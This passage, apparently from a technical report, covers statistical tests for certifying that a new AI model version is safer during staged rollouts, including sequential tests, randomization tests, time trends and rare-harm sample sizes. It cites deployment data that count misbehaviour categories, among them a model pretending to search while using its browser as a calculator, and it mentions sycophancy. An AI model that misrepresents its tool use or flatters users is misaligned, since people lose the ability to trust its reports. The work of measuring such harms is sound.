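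A worse version can finish such a release without breaking the release's guarantee. For example, if the new version harms 6 in 10,000 users, the old one harms 5 in 10,000, and the budget is 50 additional harms, the new version can serve about 500,000 users before using it up. The developer could still use this algorithm to choose the stage sizes and run an exact test for the certificate. If the number of users per stage is fixed in advance, the stage sizes depend only on the counts so far, so the usual recursion gives the path coefficients.

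### Always-valid p-values and confidence sequences

Uber's test belongs to a larger class of methods that allow any number of unplanned checks. An *always-valid p-value* $p_t$ is recalculated as data arrive and satisfies

$$P(p_t \le \alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha$$

when the null hypothesis is true. A *confidence sequence* does the same for estimates. It gives an interval at every moment, and with a probability of at least 95%, all of the intervals contain the true value. The developer can stop for any reason, including how the results look so far.

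Such a p-value can be exact even when harm reports steer the traffic. Suppose each arriving user gets the new version with a probability $p$, which can depend on everything that has happened before. If the versions are equally harmful, a user who reports harm had the new version with probability $p$. If the new version caused half as many harms, that probability would be

$$q = \frac{0.5\,p}{1-p+0.5\,p}$$

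The developer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each harm on the new version multiplies it by $q/p$, and each harm on the old version multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. With an even split, these factors are 2/3 and 4/3. When the new version has 90% of the traffic, they are about 0.91 and 1.82, because a harm on the old version is then less likely.

If the versions are equally harmful, the average factor is

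$$p\cdot\frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = 1$$

so the score doesn't tend to rise or fall. Statisticians call a process like this a *martingale*. Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore certify the new version as soon as the score reaches 20. If the new version is worse, the score falls on average, so the 5% limit covers that part of the null hypothesis too. The total-harms and unconditional tests need a separate check for it.

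This method also needs less information about the allocation rule because its score, unlike a path coefficient, uses only the probabilities that applied in the actual rollout. An engineer can therefore lower the new version's share by hand without invalidating the score, as long as the system still assigns each user at random and records the probability.

*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists several extensions of always-valid methods to adaptive experiments. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) applies such methods to systems that combine a cheap automatic score with occasional human audits. It builds one confidence sequence for the average automatic score and another for the average gap between that score and the true value, then combines them. The system can use the full history to choose which option to test next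 and whether to request an audit. A rollout could combine an automated harm grader with human reviewers in this way.

### What unlimited checking costs

If the new version causes half as many harms and traffic is evenly split, the score above takes about 55 harms on average to reach 20. If the rollout ends at 60 harms, the score will have reached 20 in about two-thirds of rollouts. With a single test after 60 harms, the new version would pass if it accounted for at most 23 of them, which would happen 83% of the time. The score sometimes reaches 20 much earlier, but a developer who must end the rollout by 60 harms loses about 15 percentage points of power by using it instead of the single test.

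The confidence sequence that Zhao and colleagues use has a similar cost. For the difference between two harm rates, it is

$$\hat\theta_N - \hat\theta_O \pm \sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau)}{\tau}\left(-2\ln\alpha + \ln\frac{V+\tau}{V}\right)}$$

where $V$ is the estimated variance of the observed difference and $\tau$ sets the range of differences that the developer expects. At the 95% level, the margin is never less than 3.03 standard errors, even with the best choice of $\tau$ for that sample size. An ordinary interval uses 1.96, so the confidence sequence needs about 2.4 times as many users to be equally narrow. If the developer commits to five equally spaced checks, 2.41 standard errors are enough.

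Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare harms. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* uses a variance of 1/4 per observation, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1. At a harm rate of one in a thousand, the true variance is about 250 times smaller, so the interval is roughly 16 times wider than the true variance would give. Confidence sequences based on a normal approximation are narrower, but they lose the exact guarantee, and the approximation is worst at early checks with few harms.

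A developer who can set a maximum sample size can avoid most of the power loss. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, start from an ordinary test with a planned sample size. At each check, they calculate the probability that this test will eventually reject, assuming the null hypothesis holds for all the remaining data. They stop when that probability passes a threshold.

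In the 60-harm example, the planned test has an error rate of 4.6%. If the versions are equally harmful, the predicted probability of rejection is a martingale that starts at 4.6%. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 95% is at most 4.6%/0.95, or 4.9%. The developer can therefore certify whenever the predicted probability is at least 95%. After 40 harms, this requires that the new version caused at most nine, whereas an ordinary test would have allowed up to 14. The final rule is still at most 23 of the 60 harms, so the developer can stop early without losing power.

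*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves more generally that for any valid test planned for $N$ observations, there is an always-valid test that gives the same answer at $N$. Stopping earlier may produce a number between 0 and 1 instead of a clear decision. The developer can use that number as the significance level for a follow-up test on new data. In the example, nine harms out of 40 on the new version would give 0.98.

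If the rule is adaptive, the developer again needs to know how it will divide future traffic to predict the planned test's result. This requires running the recursion forward from the current table, which gives up the score's main advantage. Other always-valid methods keep that advantage by weighting each outcome by one over its assignment probability. But a harm on a version with 1% of the traffic then counts a hundred times, so the intervals become very wide as one version's share shrinks. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference* cites work by Liang and Bojinov that mixes a fixed random assignment into the adaptive rule. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) makes the estimates more precise by adjusting for participants' characteristics.

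### Checking at any time when reports are late

The score also works with late reports. The developer adds users to it in the order of their exposure, and only after their reporting windows have closed. The developer can still use reports to shift traffic as they arrive, even if reports about one version are slower. Each user's assignment probability was set before that user's outcome existed, so the average factor under equal harm rates is still 1. With path coefficients, the developer had to search for the worst case over reporting delays.

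Lindon and Kallus analyze the data before the windows close. They prove that the error in the difference between the two versions' weighted totals is generally not a martingale under any ordering of the information.

Suppose a user would report harm on day 1 with the new version and on day 5 with the old one. If day 1 passes without a report, the user must have the old version, so the error that will appear on day 5 is already determined. The error is therefore not a martingale, because nothing known earlier can predict a martingale's next change. Lindon and Kallus solve this by making a separate confidence sequence for each version, each with half of the permitted error rate, and adding the two margins. In 99% of 200 simulated assignments of 500 users, the resulting 95% intervals for the difference contained the true value at every moment.

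They mention earlier always-valid tests for event times, but these assume *proportional hazards*, meaning that one version's risk is the same multiple of the other's at every time after exposure. A memory leak violates this assumption because the risk of a crash rises as memory runs out. A harm that develops over many conversations with a chat model would probably violate it too.

Lindon and Kallus expect that, in many cases, experimenters will keep monitoring until every user has been observed for a window chosen in advance. They say continuous monitoring here is not meant for stopping early and declaring a winner, because later events can change which version looks better.

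## Changing traffic, repeat users and tests based on the randomization

The conditional and unconditional exact tests assume that users' outcomes are exchangeable. That assumption fails if the background harm rate changes partway through the rollout. People ask a chat model for different things during exams than in August. A new trick for getting round its safeguards can spread in a day, and the developer may edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model gets before each conversation. One person can also have hundreds of conversations, which are more like each other than like anyone else's.

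Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues explain in *A Dirty Dozen* (2017) that seasonality and other product launches affect both groups evenly when an experiment keeps a constant traffic split. In a staged rollout, the new version's share grows, so its users arrive later on average than the old version's. Anything that makes later users safer therefore makes the new version look safer.

### Equal every week, unequal in total

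Suppose both versions harm 20 in 10,000 users in week 1. The developer then improves the system prompt that they share, and both harm 10 in 10,000 in week 2. The rollout serves 100,000 users a week, and the new version gets 10% of them in week 1 and 50% in week 2. Every harm report has arrived, and these are the expected counts:

| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, harms / users | 20 / 10,000 | 180 / 90,000 |
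| Week 2, harms / users | 50 / 50,000 | 50 / 50,000 |
| Total, harms / users | 70 / 60,000 | 230 / 140,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 users, both weeks | 11.7 | 16.4 |

The pooled comparison gives a $z$ statistic of about 2.5 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.006. Even if the developer had fixed the weekly shares in advance, using Fisher's test at the 5% level would lead them to falsely certify the new version in about four out of five such rollouts. Late reports produced the same pattern in an earlier example, but waiting for more reports doesn't help here.

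This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which comparing totals gives a different result from comparing within every part. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) reports from Microsoft that the paradox makes it easy to pick the wrong winner when a new version's traffic increases gradually. If the background harm rate had risen instead, the new version would have looked worse, and the developer might have missed a certificate it deserved.

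Path coefficients don't correct this error, because tests that use them assume that each user was equally likely to be harmed. In the four-user rollout with one harm, the total-harms test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the table old 1/1, new 0/3, since that table occurs only when the harm falls on the first of the four users. If the first two users each have a 20% chance of harm and the last two each have a 5% chance, the single harm falls on the first user 41% of the time.

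### How much harm rates move during a deployment

The best public evidence on how much these rates change comes from the OpenAI study that simulated deployments before release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about tools, they compared how much the weekly rate varied within one deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next.

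The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. For a typical category, a developer who compared this month's model with last month's could therefore easily mistake a change in traffic for a change in safety. Above the 75th percentile, changes between deployments were larger than variation within them. For example, the rate of hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

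Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the weekly variation doesn't come only from users. They left GPT-5.4 out of the weekly comparison because its data covered too little of its deployment. The sample included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

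Chance must account for some of the variation too. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. At the measured rate of 5.6 per 100,000, the self-harm category would average less than one case a week, so its weekly rate would vary a lot even if nothing had changed. More common categories are more informative. Fabricated facts occurred in about 268 per 100,000 GPT-5.2 responses, or about 70 cases a week, so chance alone would typically move the weekly rate by only about 12%.

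Another comparison in the same study used GPT-5.4, with the same settings, to continue conversations sampled from its own deployment in March and from the GPT-5.2 deployment in December and January. The two rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 in the category with the largest difference. Users didn't cause all of this difference, because the older conversations also contained earlier answers by GPT-5.2, but a twofold change like the one in the two-week example is plausible.

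### How strong a trend has to be

In *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) simulated trials of 100 patients in which all treatments were equally good. The success rate started at 30% and rose steadily during the trial. Under Thompson sampling and the forward-looking Gittins index, the type I error rate became substantially too high once the total rise reached eight percentage points. Under a rule that minimises failures for a given level of power, even a rise of 24 points had practically no effect on it. That rule shifts allocation less aggressively, so each treatment group has a similar mix of early and late patients.

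Extra traffic doesn't reduce this bias, just as it didn't reduce the bias from late reports, so a developer can't apply the one-quarter threshold to a large rollout. Suppose the harm rate in the two-week example falls only from 10 to 9 in 10,000. With 100,000 users a week, $z$ is about 0.3 and the trend hardly matters, but with ten million users a week, $z$ is about 3.2 and the one-sided p-value is below 0.001.

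A developer who knows what is changing can adjust for it in the analysis. Villar and colleagues simulated three-treatment trials in which the share of patients with a favourable biomarker rose from 50% to 95%. Under the Gittins rule, the error rate was about 17%, and including the biomarker in the analysis reduced it to about 6%. A developer could adjust for country, language or account type in the same way, but probably has no record of why people's prompts changed.

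### Rerunning the rollout with the outcomes fixed

A *randomization test* needs no model of the trend. It relies on the one thing the developer controls, the random assignment of users to versions. Simon and Simon (2011), in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, describe the test for any rule that assigns patients at random with probabilities based on earlier data. For a rollout, it works like this:

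1. List the users in order of arrival, with each user's outcome and the time when it became known. Remove the versions they received.
2. Run the allocation rule again from the first user. It draws a version for each user with its usual probabilities, but the user's outcome stays the same whichever version it draws. Later draws respond to these outcomes as they would have in the rollout.
3. Calculate the test statistic, such as the old version's harm rate minus the new version's.
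4. Repeat this many times. Counting the real rollout as one of the runs, the p-value is the share of runs with a statistic at least as favourable to the new version as the real one.

If the version makes no difference, each user would have had the same outcome on either one, so the real rollout is just another run of the same procedure. In symbols, if $y$ is the full list of outcomes, $c_i$ is the version given to user $i$ and $H_i$ is the data available just before that assignment, then

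$$P(y, c) = P(y)\prod_i P(c_i \mid H_i)$$

The product contains only the rule's probabilities, which the reruns reproduce. The factor $P(y)$ can have any form, so the harm rate can rise, fall or jump without affecting the test. The ECMO p-value of 0.051 came from an exact calculation of this kind.

Simon and Simon tested the method on simulated trials of 50 patients with two equally good treatments. The first ten patients had an even chance of either treatment, and the rule then favoured whichever had better outcomes so far. With no trend, a standard test at the 5% level had an error rate of 4.9%. When outcomes improved steadily over the trial, the standard test's error rate rose to 20.5%, while the randomization test's stayed at 5.0%. The trend was very large, about ten times the standard deviation of patients' outcomes around it, so an error rate of 20.5% is possible but not typical.

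The formula requires that, given the earlier outcomes, earlier assignments don't affect later users' outcomes. This can fail if the new version causes a harm that makes the news, because users of both versions may then start reporting more. The versions can also compete for computing resources. *Online Experiments* (Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker, 2010) describes an experiment in which two versions of a web page shared a cache. The version with more traffic filled most of it, which slowed the other version down. Simon and Simon simulated a violation in which each patient's outcome depended on the current assignment probability, and found an error rate of 6.4%, which is too high, but not by much.

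A rerun takes little compute when the developer updates the split in blocks, because the program only has to draw how many of a block's users, and how many of its harmed users, got each version, rather than simulate millions of harmless conversations one by one. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) extends the approach to rules that also use each user's characteristics, and gives faster ways to generate the reruns for several common rules.

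### When the rule leaves little to chance

A randomization test has little power if the rule could hardly have assigned users differently. Take a rule that gives each user the version with fewer harm reports with probability $r$, and flips a coin for ties. Suppose that only the first of 20 users reports harm. The most favourable result puts this user on the old version and the other 19 on the new one, which has probability

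$$\tfrac12\,r^{19}$$

This is the smallest p-value the test can give for these outcomes. It is 0.007 if $r$ is 80%, 0.07 if $r$ is 90% and 0.19 if $r$ is 95%. If the rule always picks the version with fewer reports, the p-value is 0.5, because the first coin flip determines every later assignment. The total-harms test gives 0.05 in that case, but only by assuming that all 20 users were equally likely to be harmed.

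Baas and colleagues point out that the original play-the-winner rule has the same problem at any sample size. Once the outcomes are fixed, only two sequences of assignments are possible, one for each treatment the first patient could get. If a rule assigns every patient without randomness, a randomization test is impossible.

In trials, the loss of power can be large. Villar and colleagues simulated 150 patients under the forward-looking Gittins index, with success rates of 70% and 30%. The randomization test detected the difference 61% of the time, compared with 81% for an adjusted Fisher's test and 99% under an even split. With a trend of 16 percentage points, the randomization test still had 60% power, while a regression model that included the trend had 74%. However, that model used the correct form of the trend, which a developer wouldn't know.

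A less aggressive rule loses less power. In trials that would have had 90% power with even randomization, Simon and Simon's adaptive rule and randomization test had 76% power with 50 patients and 85% with 100. Capping either treatment's share at 67% raised power to 82% with 50 patients and left it at 85% with 100.

*A Novel Statistical Test for Treatment Differences in Clinical Trials* (Barnett, Villar and colleagues, 2020) proposes the count-based allocation probability test described earlier to address this loss of power. The test's critical values assume a constant success rate, so it does not protect against trends. A developer could keep that protection by using the count, or the rule's last allocation probability, as the statistic in a randomization test, but would need to check the power of that test.

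### Comparing users within each block

If the split stays constant within each block, the developer can compare users block by block. In the two-week example, the new version had 10% of the users and 10% of the harms in week 1, then 50% of both in week 2, so comparing users within each week removes the false difference.

Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, simulated this approach in trials of 200 patients, with and without a rise of 25 percentage points in both treatments' success rates. With a rule that shifts patients gently, the error rate stayed at about 5% for 2 to 100 blocks. This result provides little evidence about the value of stratifying, because the same rule had an error rate of only 3% without it.

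They also tested a more aggressive Bayesian rule. Without stratification, the trend doubled its error rate from 7% to 14%. With four blocks and a stratified analysis, the error rate was 8% with or without the trend. With ten blocks, it was 10% with the trend and 13% without. Stratifying therefore seems to have removed the effect of the trend. The remaining excess probably comes from the Bayesian analysis, which has no exact guarantee on the error rate.

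An exact version of the test treats the number of harms in each block as fixed, as suggested earlier for repeated checks. If the versions are equally harmful, Fisher's formula gives the probability of each possible number of harms on the new version within a block. The formula doesn't depend on the harm rate, so the rate can differ between blocks. The developer multiplies this probability by the probability that the rule chose the block's split, and carries the calculation forward from block to block. If the rule and the statistic use only each block's counts, and assignment within blocks is random, this gives the same p-value as a randomization test with unlimited reruns. Trends within a block don't invalidate the test either, because the split is constant within each block.

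The statistic should also compare the two versions within each block. A good choice is to take the number of harms on the new version in each block, subtract the number expected from its share of that block's users, and add up the differences. The pooled difference in harm rates would still give a valid test, but the trend would add noise to it.

Each block's contribution to this comparison is roughly proportional to $h\,p(1-p)$, where $h$ is the number of harms in the block and $p$ is the new version's share. A 90% share provides 36% as much information per harm as an even split, and a 99% share provides 4%. Very small blocks also reduce power. With 100 blocks of two patients, Chandereng and Chappell's gentle rule had 49% power to detect a difference between success rates of 25% and 45%, compared with 91% for four blocks. If both patients in a block get the same treatment, that block provides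 no information about which treatment is better.

Like the total-harms test, the block test can support a safety claim only with a check for a new version that is worse, and this check is harder when each block can have its own harm rate. The always-valid score described earlier avoids this difficulty because it compares each harm with the new version's share at the moment of assignment, so changes in the background harm rate cancel out. With the expected counts from the two-week example, the score would end at about 0.00008, far below the 20 needed for a certificate.

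None of these methods can correct for a change that affects only one version. Kohavi and colleagues mention experiments in which engineers fixed a bug only in the control version. In another experiment they describe, the new version appeared 2% better until an hourly graph showed that the whole difference came from seven hours when an editorial error had made the two websites differ. If the developer edits the system prompt for the new version alone, the result is a different version that needs a new test.

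The recorded shares must also be correct. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend checking whether the ratio of users in the two groups matches the intended one, because a mismatch usually means the experiment has severe selection bias. In an adaptive rollout, the developer should run this check separately for each block, since the intended ratio keeps changing.

### Users with many conversations

Suppose traffic is evenly split, each user keeps the same version, and all five harm reports are about the old version. If both versions have the same harm rate, the probability of this is about 1/32, or 0.03, when the reports come from five different users. When one user sent all five, the probability is 1/2, because that user had an even chance of getting the old version.

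Kohavi and colleagues warn that treating page views or sessions as independent makes too many experiments look significant, because those from the same user are correlated. If each user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them is $\rho$, the variance of the harm rate is larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. A one-sided test with a nominal error rate of 5% would have an actual error rate of about 12%, even with a constant traffic split.

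The simplest remedy is to randomize by user and give each user one outcome: whether there was at least one harm report within the reporting window. This keeps heavy users, including automated accounts, from dominating the result. Kohavi and colleagues found an automated account that "clicked" 600,000 times in a month, and they note that such accounts have the least effect on measures that are either 0 or 1 for each user.

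Counting users rather than conversations also avoids using a denominator that the new model version can change. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Microsoft experiment in which a homepage seemed to load 8.3% more slowly after its links were changed to open in a new tab. Users no longer pressed the back button to return to the homepage, so the average no longer included those fast reloads. Similarly, if the same work takes twice as many conversations with a new model version, the harm rate per conversation can halve even though just as many people are harmed.

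Randomizing by user creates its own time trend, because frequent users tend to appear first. Suppose half of all users talk to the model every day and the other half once a week, and each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. With a seven-day reporting window, users who first appear on day 1 have an average risk of about 6 in 10,000. Nearly everyone who first appears later is a weekly user, with a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the new version's share of traffic rises during that week, a pooled test will make it look safer than it is. The developer should assign each user to the block in which they were first exposed and compare users within blocks.

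When the new version's share of traffic rises, the developer should apply the new split only to users who haven't yet been assigned. Moving existing users from the old version to the new one would give some people both versions within a single reporting window, and the developer could then attribute a harm that builds up slowly to the wrong version.

Some systems randomize each conversation separately. A randomization test can handle correlated conversations, because it holds all their outcomes fixed. But if the model remembers earlier conversations, or a user has come to trust it too much, the version used on Monday can affect whether Tuesday's conversation causes harm. The test then loses its guarantee.

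## Rare harms and large user populations

Baas and colleagues' program can run exact tests with up to about 1,000 participants. *A Computational Method for Type I Error Rate Control* reports that the practical limit used to be about 100. Many harms from chat models occur only a few times in 100,000 conversations, so 1,000 users would probably produce none.

### How many conversations a rare harm takes

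Suppose the developer splits traffic evenly, tests at the one-sided 5% level and wants 80% power. For rare harms, the standard large-sample formula gives the number of exposures each version needs:

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(\theta_O+\theta_N)}{(\theta_O-\theta_N)^2}$$

If the new version halves the harm rate, this simplifies to about $37/\theta_O$. The developer can therefore expect about 37 harms on the old version and 19 on the new one, however rare the harm is. An exact test needs slightly more.

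In the ChatGPT data that Williams and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses. Before seeing the deployment data, they had forecast 1.7 per 100,000. The table shows how many conversations each version would need for a test to detect a halving of the rate, with one graded response per conversation.

| Harm | Rate per 100,000 | Conversations per version |
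|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking, measured | 35 | 106,000 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 810,000 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 1.0 million |
| Calculator hacking, forecast | 1.7 | 2.2 million |
| A failure in one of 10 million conversations | 0.01 | 370 million |

A developer who relied on the forecast would have planned a rollout about 20 times larger than necessary. An error in the other direction would have left the rollout far too small.

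The number of conversations needed depends as much on the size of the improvement as on the harm rate. At a harm rate of 35 per 100,000, showing that a new version eliminates the harm takes about 19,000 conversations per version, but detecting a 20% reduction takes about 795,000. An uneven traffic split also raises the total. If the new version had 90% of the traffic throughout, detecting a halving of the harm rate would take over half a million conversations in all, compared with 212,000 under an even split.

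Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks of traffic. If a developer split that many conversations evenly between two versions, the test could detect a halving of the harm rate in 15 of their 20 categories. The other five include self-harm, extremism and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, which are among the harms a developer would most want to rule out.

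If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million conversations have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky contexts before release and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. A rollout has to serve whichever users arrive, so it probably can't support a certificate for harms this rare.

### Why the calculation per user breaks down

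With $n$ users there are $\binom{n+3}{3}$ possible final tables, which is 148 million for 960 users and 1.6 quadrillion for 212,000. Storing one coefficient per table for the larger population would take almost 13 million gigabytes.

Computing time grows even faster. Baas and colleagues show that calculating all the path coefficients and the critical values for the total-harms test takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of users. If the calculation took one minute for 960 users, it would take about 4,500 years for 212,000.

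Almost all of those tables are irrelevant when harms are rare. If both versions harm 35 in 100,000 users, a rollout with 212,000 users will have about 74 harms, so tables with thousands of harms have practically no chance of occurring. Using blocks rules out most of the remaining tables, because the traffic split can then change only a few times.

Suppose a rollout has five stages of fixed size. The first splits traffic evenly, and each later stage gives the new version 10%, 50% or 90% of the traffic. There are $3^4 = 81$ possible split histories, and each determines how many users each version received. With at most 100 harms in total, there are 5,151 possible pairs of harm counts for the two versions. A state combines a split history with a pair of harm counts, so the calculation needs at most about 417,000 states. This is far fewer than it would need for 960 users with an update after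 each one.

Thompson sampling would increase the number of states in the exact calculation, because nearly every pair of harm counts gives a slightly different traffic split. Rounding the new version's share of traffic to the nearest 10%, between 10% and 90%, would limit the calculation to about 34 million states.

The total-harms test doesn't require states with more harms than the rollout produced. For an unconditional test, the developer can cap the harm count and add the probability of exceeding the cap to the error rate. This works only if the developer also limits the range of common harm rates that the guarantee covers.

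### Counting harms instead of users

The block recursion for $g$ contains binomial coefficients for hundreds of thousands of users. When harms are rare, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer. Let $w_k$ be stage $k$'s share of the rollout's total traffic and $p_k$ the new version's share within that stage. If the versions are equally harmful, each harm has a probability of $w_kp_k$ of falling on the new version in stage $k$ and $w_k(1-p_k)$ of falling on the old one. Given $h$ harms in total, the probability of a particular sequence of stage results is

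$$h!\prod_k \frac{[w_k(1-p_k)]^{a_k}\,[w_kp_k]^{b_k}}{a_k!\;b_k!}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the harms on the old and new versions in stage $k$. The developer adds this up over all the sequences that lead to the same final result. If the rule chooses splits at random, each sequence also needs the probability of its splits.

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. Four harms in a rollout of 200,000 users give practically the same p-value as four harms in a rollout of 200 million, if the splits are the same.

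Vaccine researchers already analyse rare harms this way. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with about 70,000 infants. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had shown no link with a rare bowel obstruction before it was licensed, but surveillance later detected about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. If the new vaccine was harmless, the investigators expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants.

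The investigators fixed the total number of cases and used an exact binomial test, in which each case had a 50% chance of being in the vaccine group if the vaccine made no difference. For one safety check, they compared vaccine cases from 21 days of follow-up with placebo cases from 102 days, so this chance fell to $21/123$, or 17%. Even with 60,000 infants, if there were eight cases and at most four were in the vaccine group, they could conclude only that the vaccine increased the risk no more than tenfold.

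In a staged rollout, the probability that a harm occurs on the new version changes from one harm to the next. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes a similar calculation for vaccine surveillance, where each event has its own matching ratio $z$, which is unexposed time divided by exposed time. If the vaccine has no effect, the event falls in the exposed group with probability $1/(1+z)$. A version with 90% of the traffic has $z = 1/9$, which gives a probability of 0.9.

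Software engineers can count errors the same way. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) treats the errors logged in a canary test as occurring at random times, at a rate that can change. It uses only the error counts to test whether the versions have equal rates.

### A two-stage rollout with four harms

Suppose a rollout has two stages with equal total traffic. The first stage splits users evenly between the old and new versions. The second sends 90% of users to the version with fewer harms in the first stage, or half to each if there is a tie. Four harms occur in total, one of them on the new version, which received 70% of all exposures.

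A test that ignores the adaptation treats each harm as having a 70% chance of falling on the new version. The p-value is then the probability that at most one of the four does:

$$0.3^4 + 4\times0.7\times0.3^3 \approx 0.084$$

For the exact test, the developer ranks all the possible results by this simple p-value but calculates their probabilities from the rule. The new version can end with 30%, 50% or 70% of the exposures. Only three results rank at least as high as the observed one:

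| New version's share | Harms on new version | p-value ignoring adaptation | Probability given four harms | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.008 | 0.0081 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.0039 | 0.012 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.084 | 0.0734 | 0.085 |

The 0.0734 in the last row adds up four possibilities, because one, two, three or all four of the harms could have occurred in the first stage. Three contributes the most. It has a probability of 1/4, and the new version can then finish with one harm and 70% of the exposures in two ways:

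- None of the three first-stage harms fell on it, and the fourth did. This has probability $1/8 \times 0.9 = 0.1125$.
- One of the three fell on it, and the fourth fell on the old version. This has probability $3/8 \times 0.1 = 0.0375$.

Together they contribute $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$. The other three possibilities contribute 0.0034, 0.0169 and 0.0156.

The exact p-value, 0.085, is almost the same as the p-value that ignores the adaptation. Neither is low enough to certify the new version at the 5% level.

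### Why one update costs so little, and when the gap grows

If the new version has a lucky first stage, the rule moves traffic towards it and makes a false certification more likely than under an even split, while an unlucky first stage has the opposite effects. Because this rule treats the two versions symmetrically, these effects cancel when there are many harms, and the ordinary test's error rate approaches the stated 5%. The old version also keeps at least 30% of the exposures, so a bad start can't decide the comparison by itself.

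The cancellation holds only on average over all the splits. In rollouts with four harms, the new version gets 70% of the exposures 36% of the time, always after doing better in the first stage. In 22% of those rollouts, it finishes with at most one harm, so the harms-and-split test gives a p-value of 0.22 for the same result.

The gap also grows if the rule shifts traffic only after a clear lead. Suppose 1,000 harms are expected during a rollout, 100 of them in an opening stage that splits traffic evenly. If the old version has at least nine more harms than the new one at the end of that stage, the new version gets all later traffic. Otherwise the split stays even. Under a normal approximation, the ordinary 5% test has an error rate of about 7%. The rule stops collecting data on the old version after a bad start but otherwise continues, and the small opening stage provides little other data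 to offset a bad start.

More frequent updates create more chances to stop at a bad moment. The randomized dynamic programming rule updates after every participant, and under that rule Fisher's test needed a stricter threshold to keep its error rate at 5%. With only a few stages, the exact calculation takes little enough computation that a developer has little reason to guess how much stricter the threshold needs to be.

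### How the tests behave near a zero harm rate

Baas and colleagues calculated error rates for two treatments that each fail 1% of the time. All the tests are two-sided at the 5% level and use the adjusted Wald statistic.

| Participants | Total-harms, adaptive | Unconditional, adaptive | Large-sample, adaptive | Total-harms, even split | Unconditional, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.67% | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
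| 240 | 4.81% | 0.07% | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 960 | 4.97% | 0.64% | 1.40% | 2.07% | 2.27% |

The unconditional and large-sample tests become very conservative because each uses the same critical value however many harms occur. With 480 users on each version and five harms, all on the old one, the adjusted Wald statistic is 1.90, below the usual critical value of 1.96, so it takes six harms to reject. If the harm rate is one in a thousand, fewer than one in a thousand rollouts of this size will have that many.

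The total-harms test's separate critical values avoid this problem under the adaptive rule. They don't help under a fixed even split, because a single harm can then produce only two tables, each with probability 1/2. When the adaptive rule updates after every user, a single harm among 960 users can produce up to 1,920 tables, because the split can also vary. The test can then reject for a set of tables whose total probability is close to 5%.

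When one treatment failed 1% of the time and the other never failed, the total-harms test detected the difference in 58% of adaptive trials with 960 participants, while the unconditional test detected it in 10%. With an even split, both tests detected it in 35% of trials. The total-harms test does better partly because it counts a lopsided split as evidence, so a certificate may rest on very few harms.

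Large-sample tests are not always conservative when harm rates are near zero. Under Neyman allocation, the Wald test's error rate reached about 15% at such rates, so a developer can't assume that rare harms make a large-sample test safe.

A few large blocks also reduce the total-harms test's advantage, because they leave few possible splits. In the two-stage rollout with four harms, the test at the 5% level rejects only for the first two results in the table, so its error rate is 1.2%.

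The developer can recover some of the unused error by recording the stage in which each harm occurred. A suitable statistic is the number of harms expected on the new version, given its share of exposures in each stage, minus the number observed. Suppose the new version has one of the four harms and received 70% of the exposures overall. If two harms occurred in each stage, the expected number is $2\times0.5+2\times0.9=2.8$ and the exact p-value is 0.032, low enough to certify. If three of the four occurred in the first stage, the expected number is 2.4 and the p-value is 0.070. The developer has to choose this statistic before the rollout, because picking the statistic with the smaller p-value afterwards would break the guarantee.

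## What AI developers do now and what a valid safety claim needs

An exact test needs random assignment, a countable harm, and a plan that the developer wrote before seeing the data. AI developers already assign some users to model versions at random, and OpenAI has begun to count harms in those randomized tests, but nobody seems to have published such a plan.

### How new model versions reach users

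OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. A candidate first goes through offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts, then safety evaluations and spot checks by staff. OpenAI then runs an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the update to everyone.

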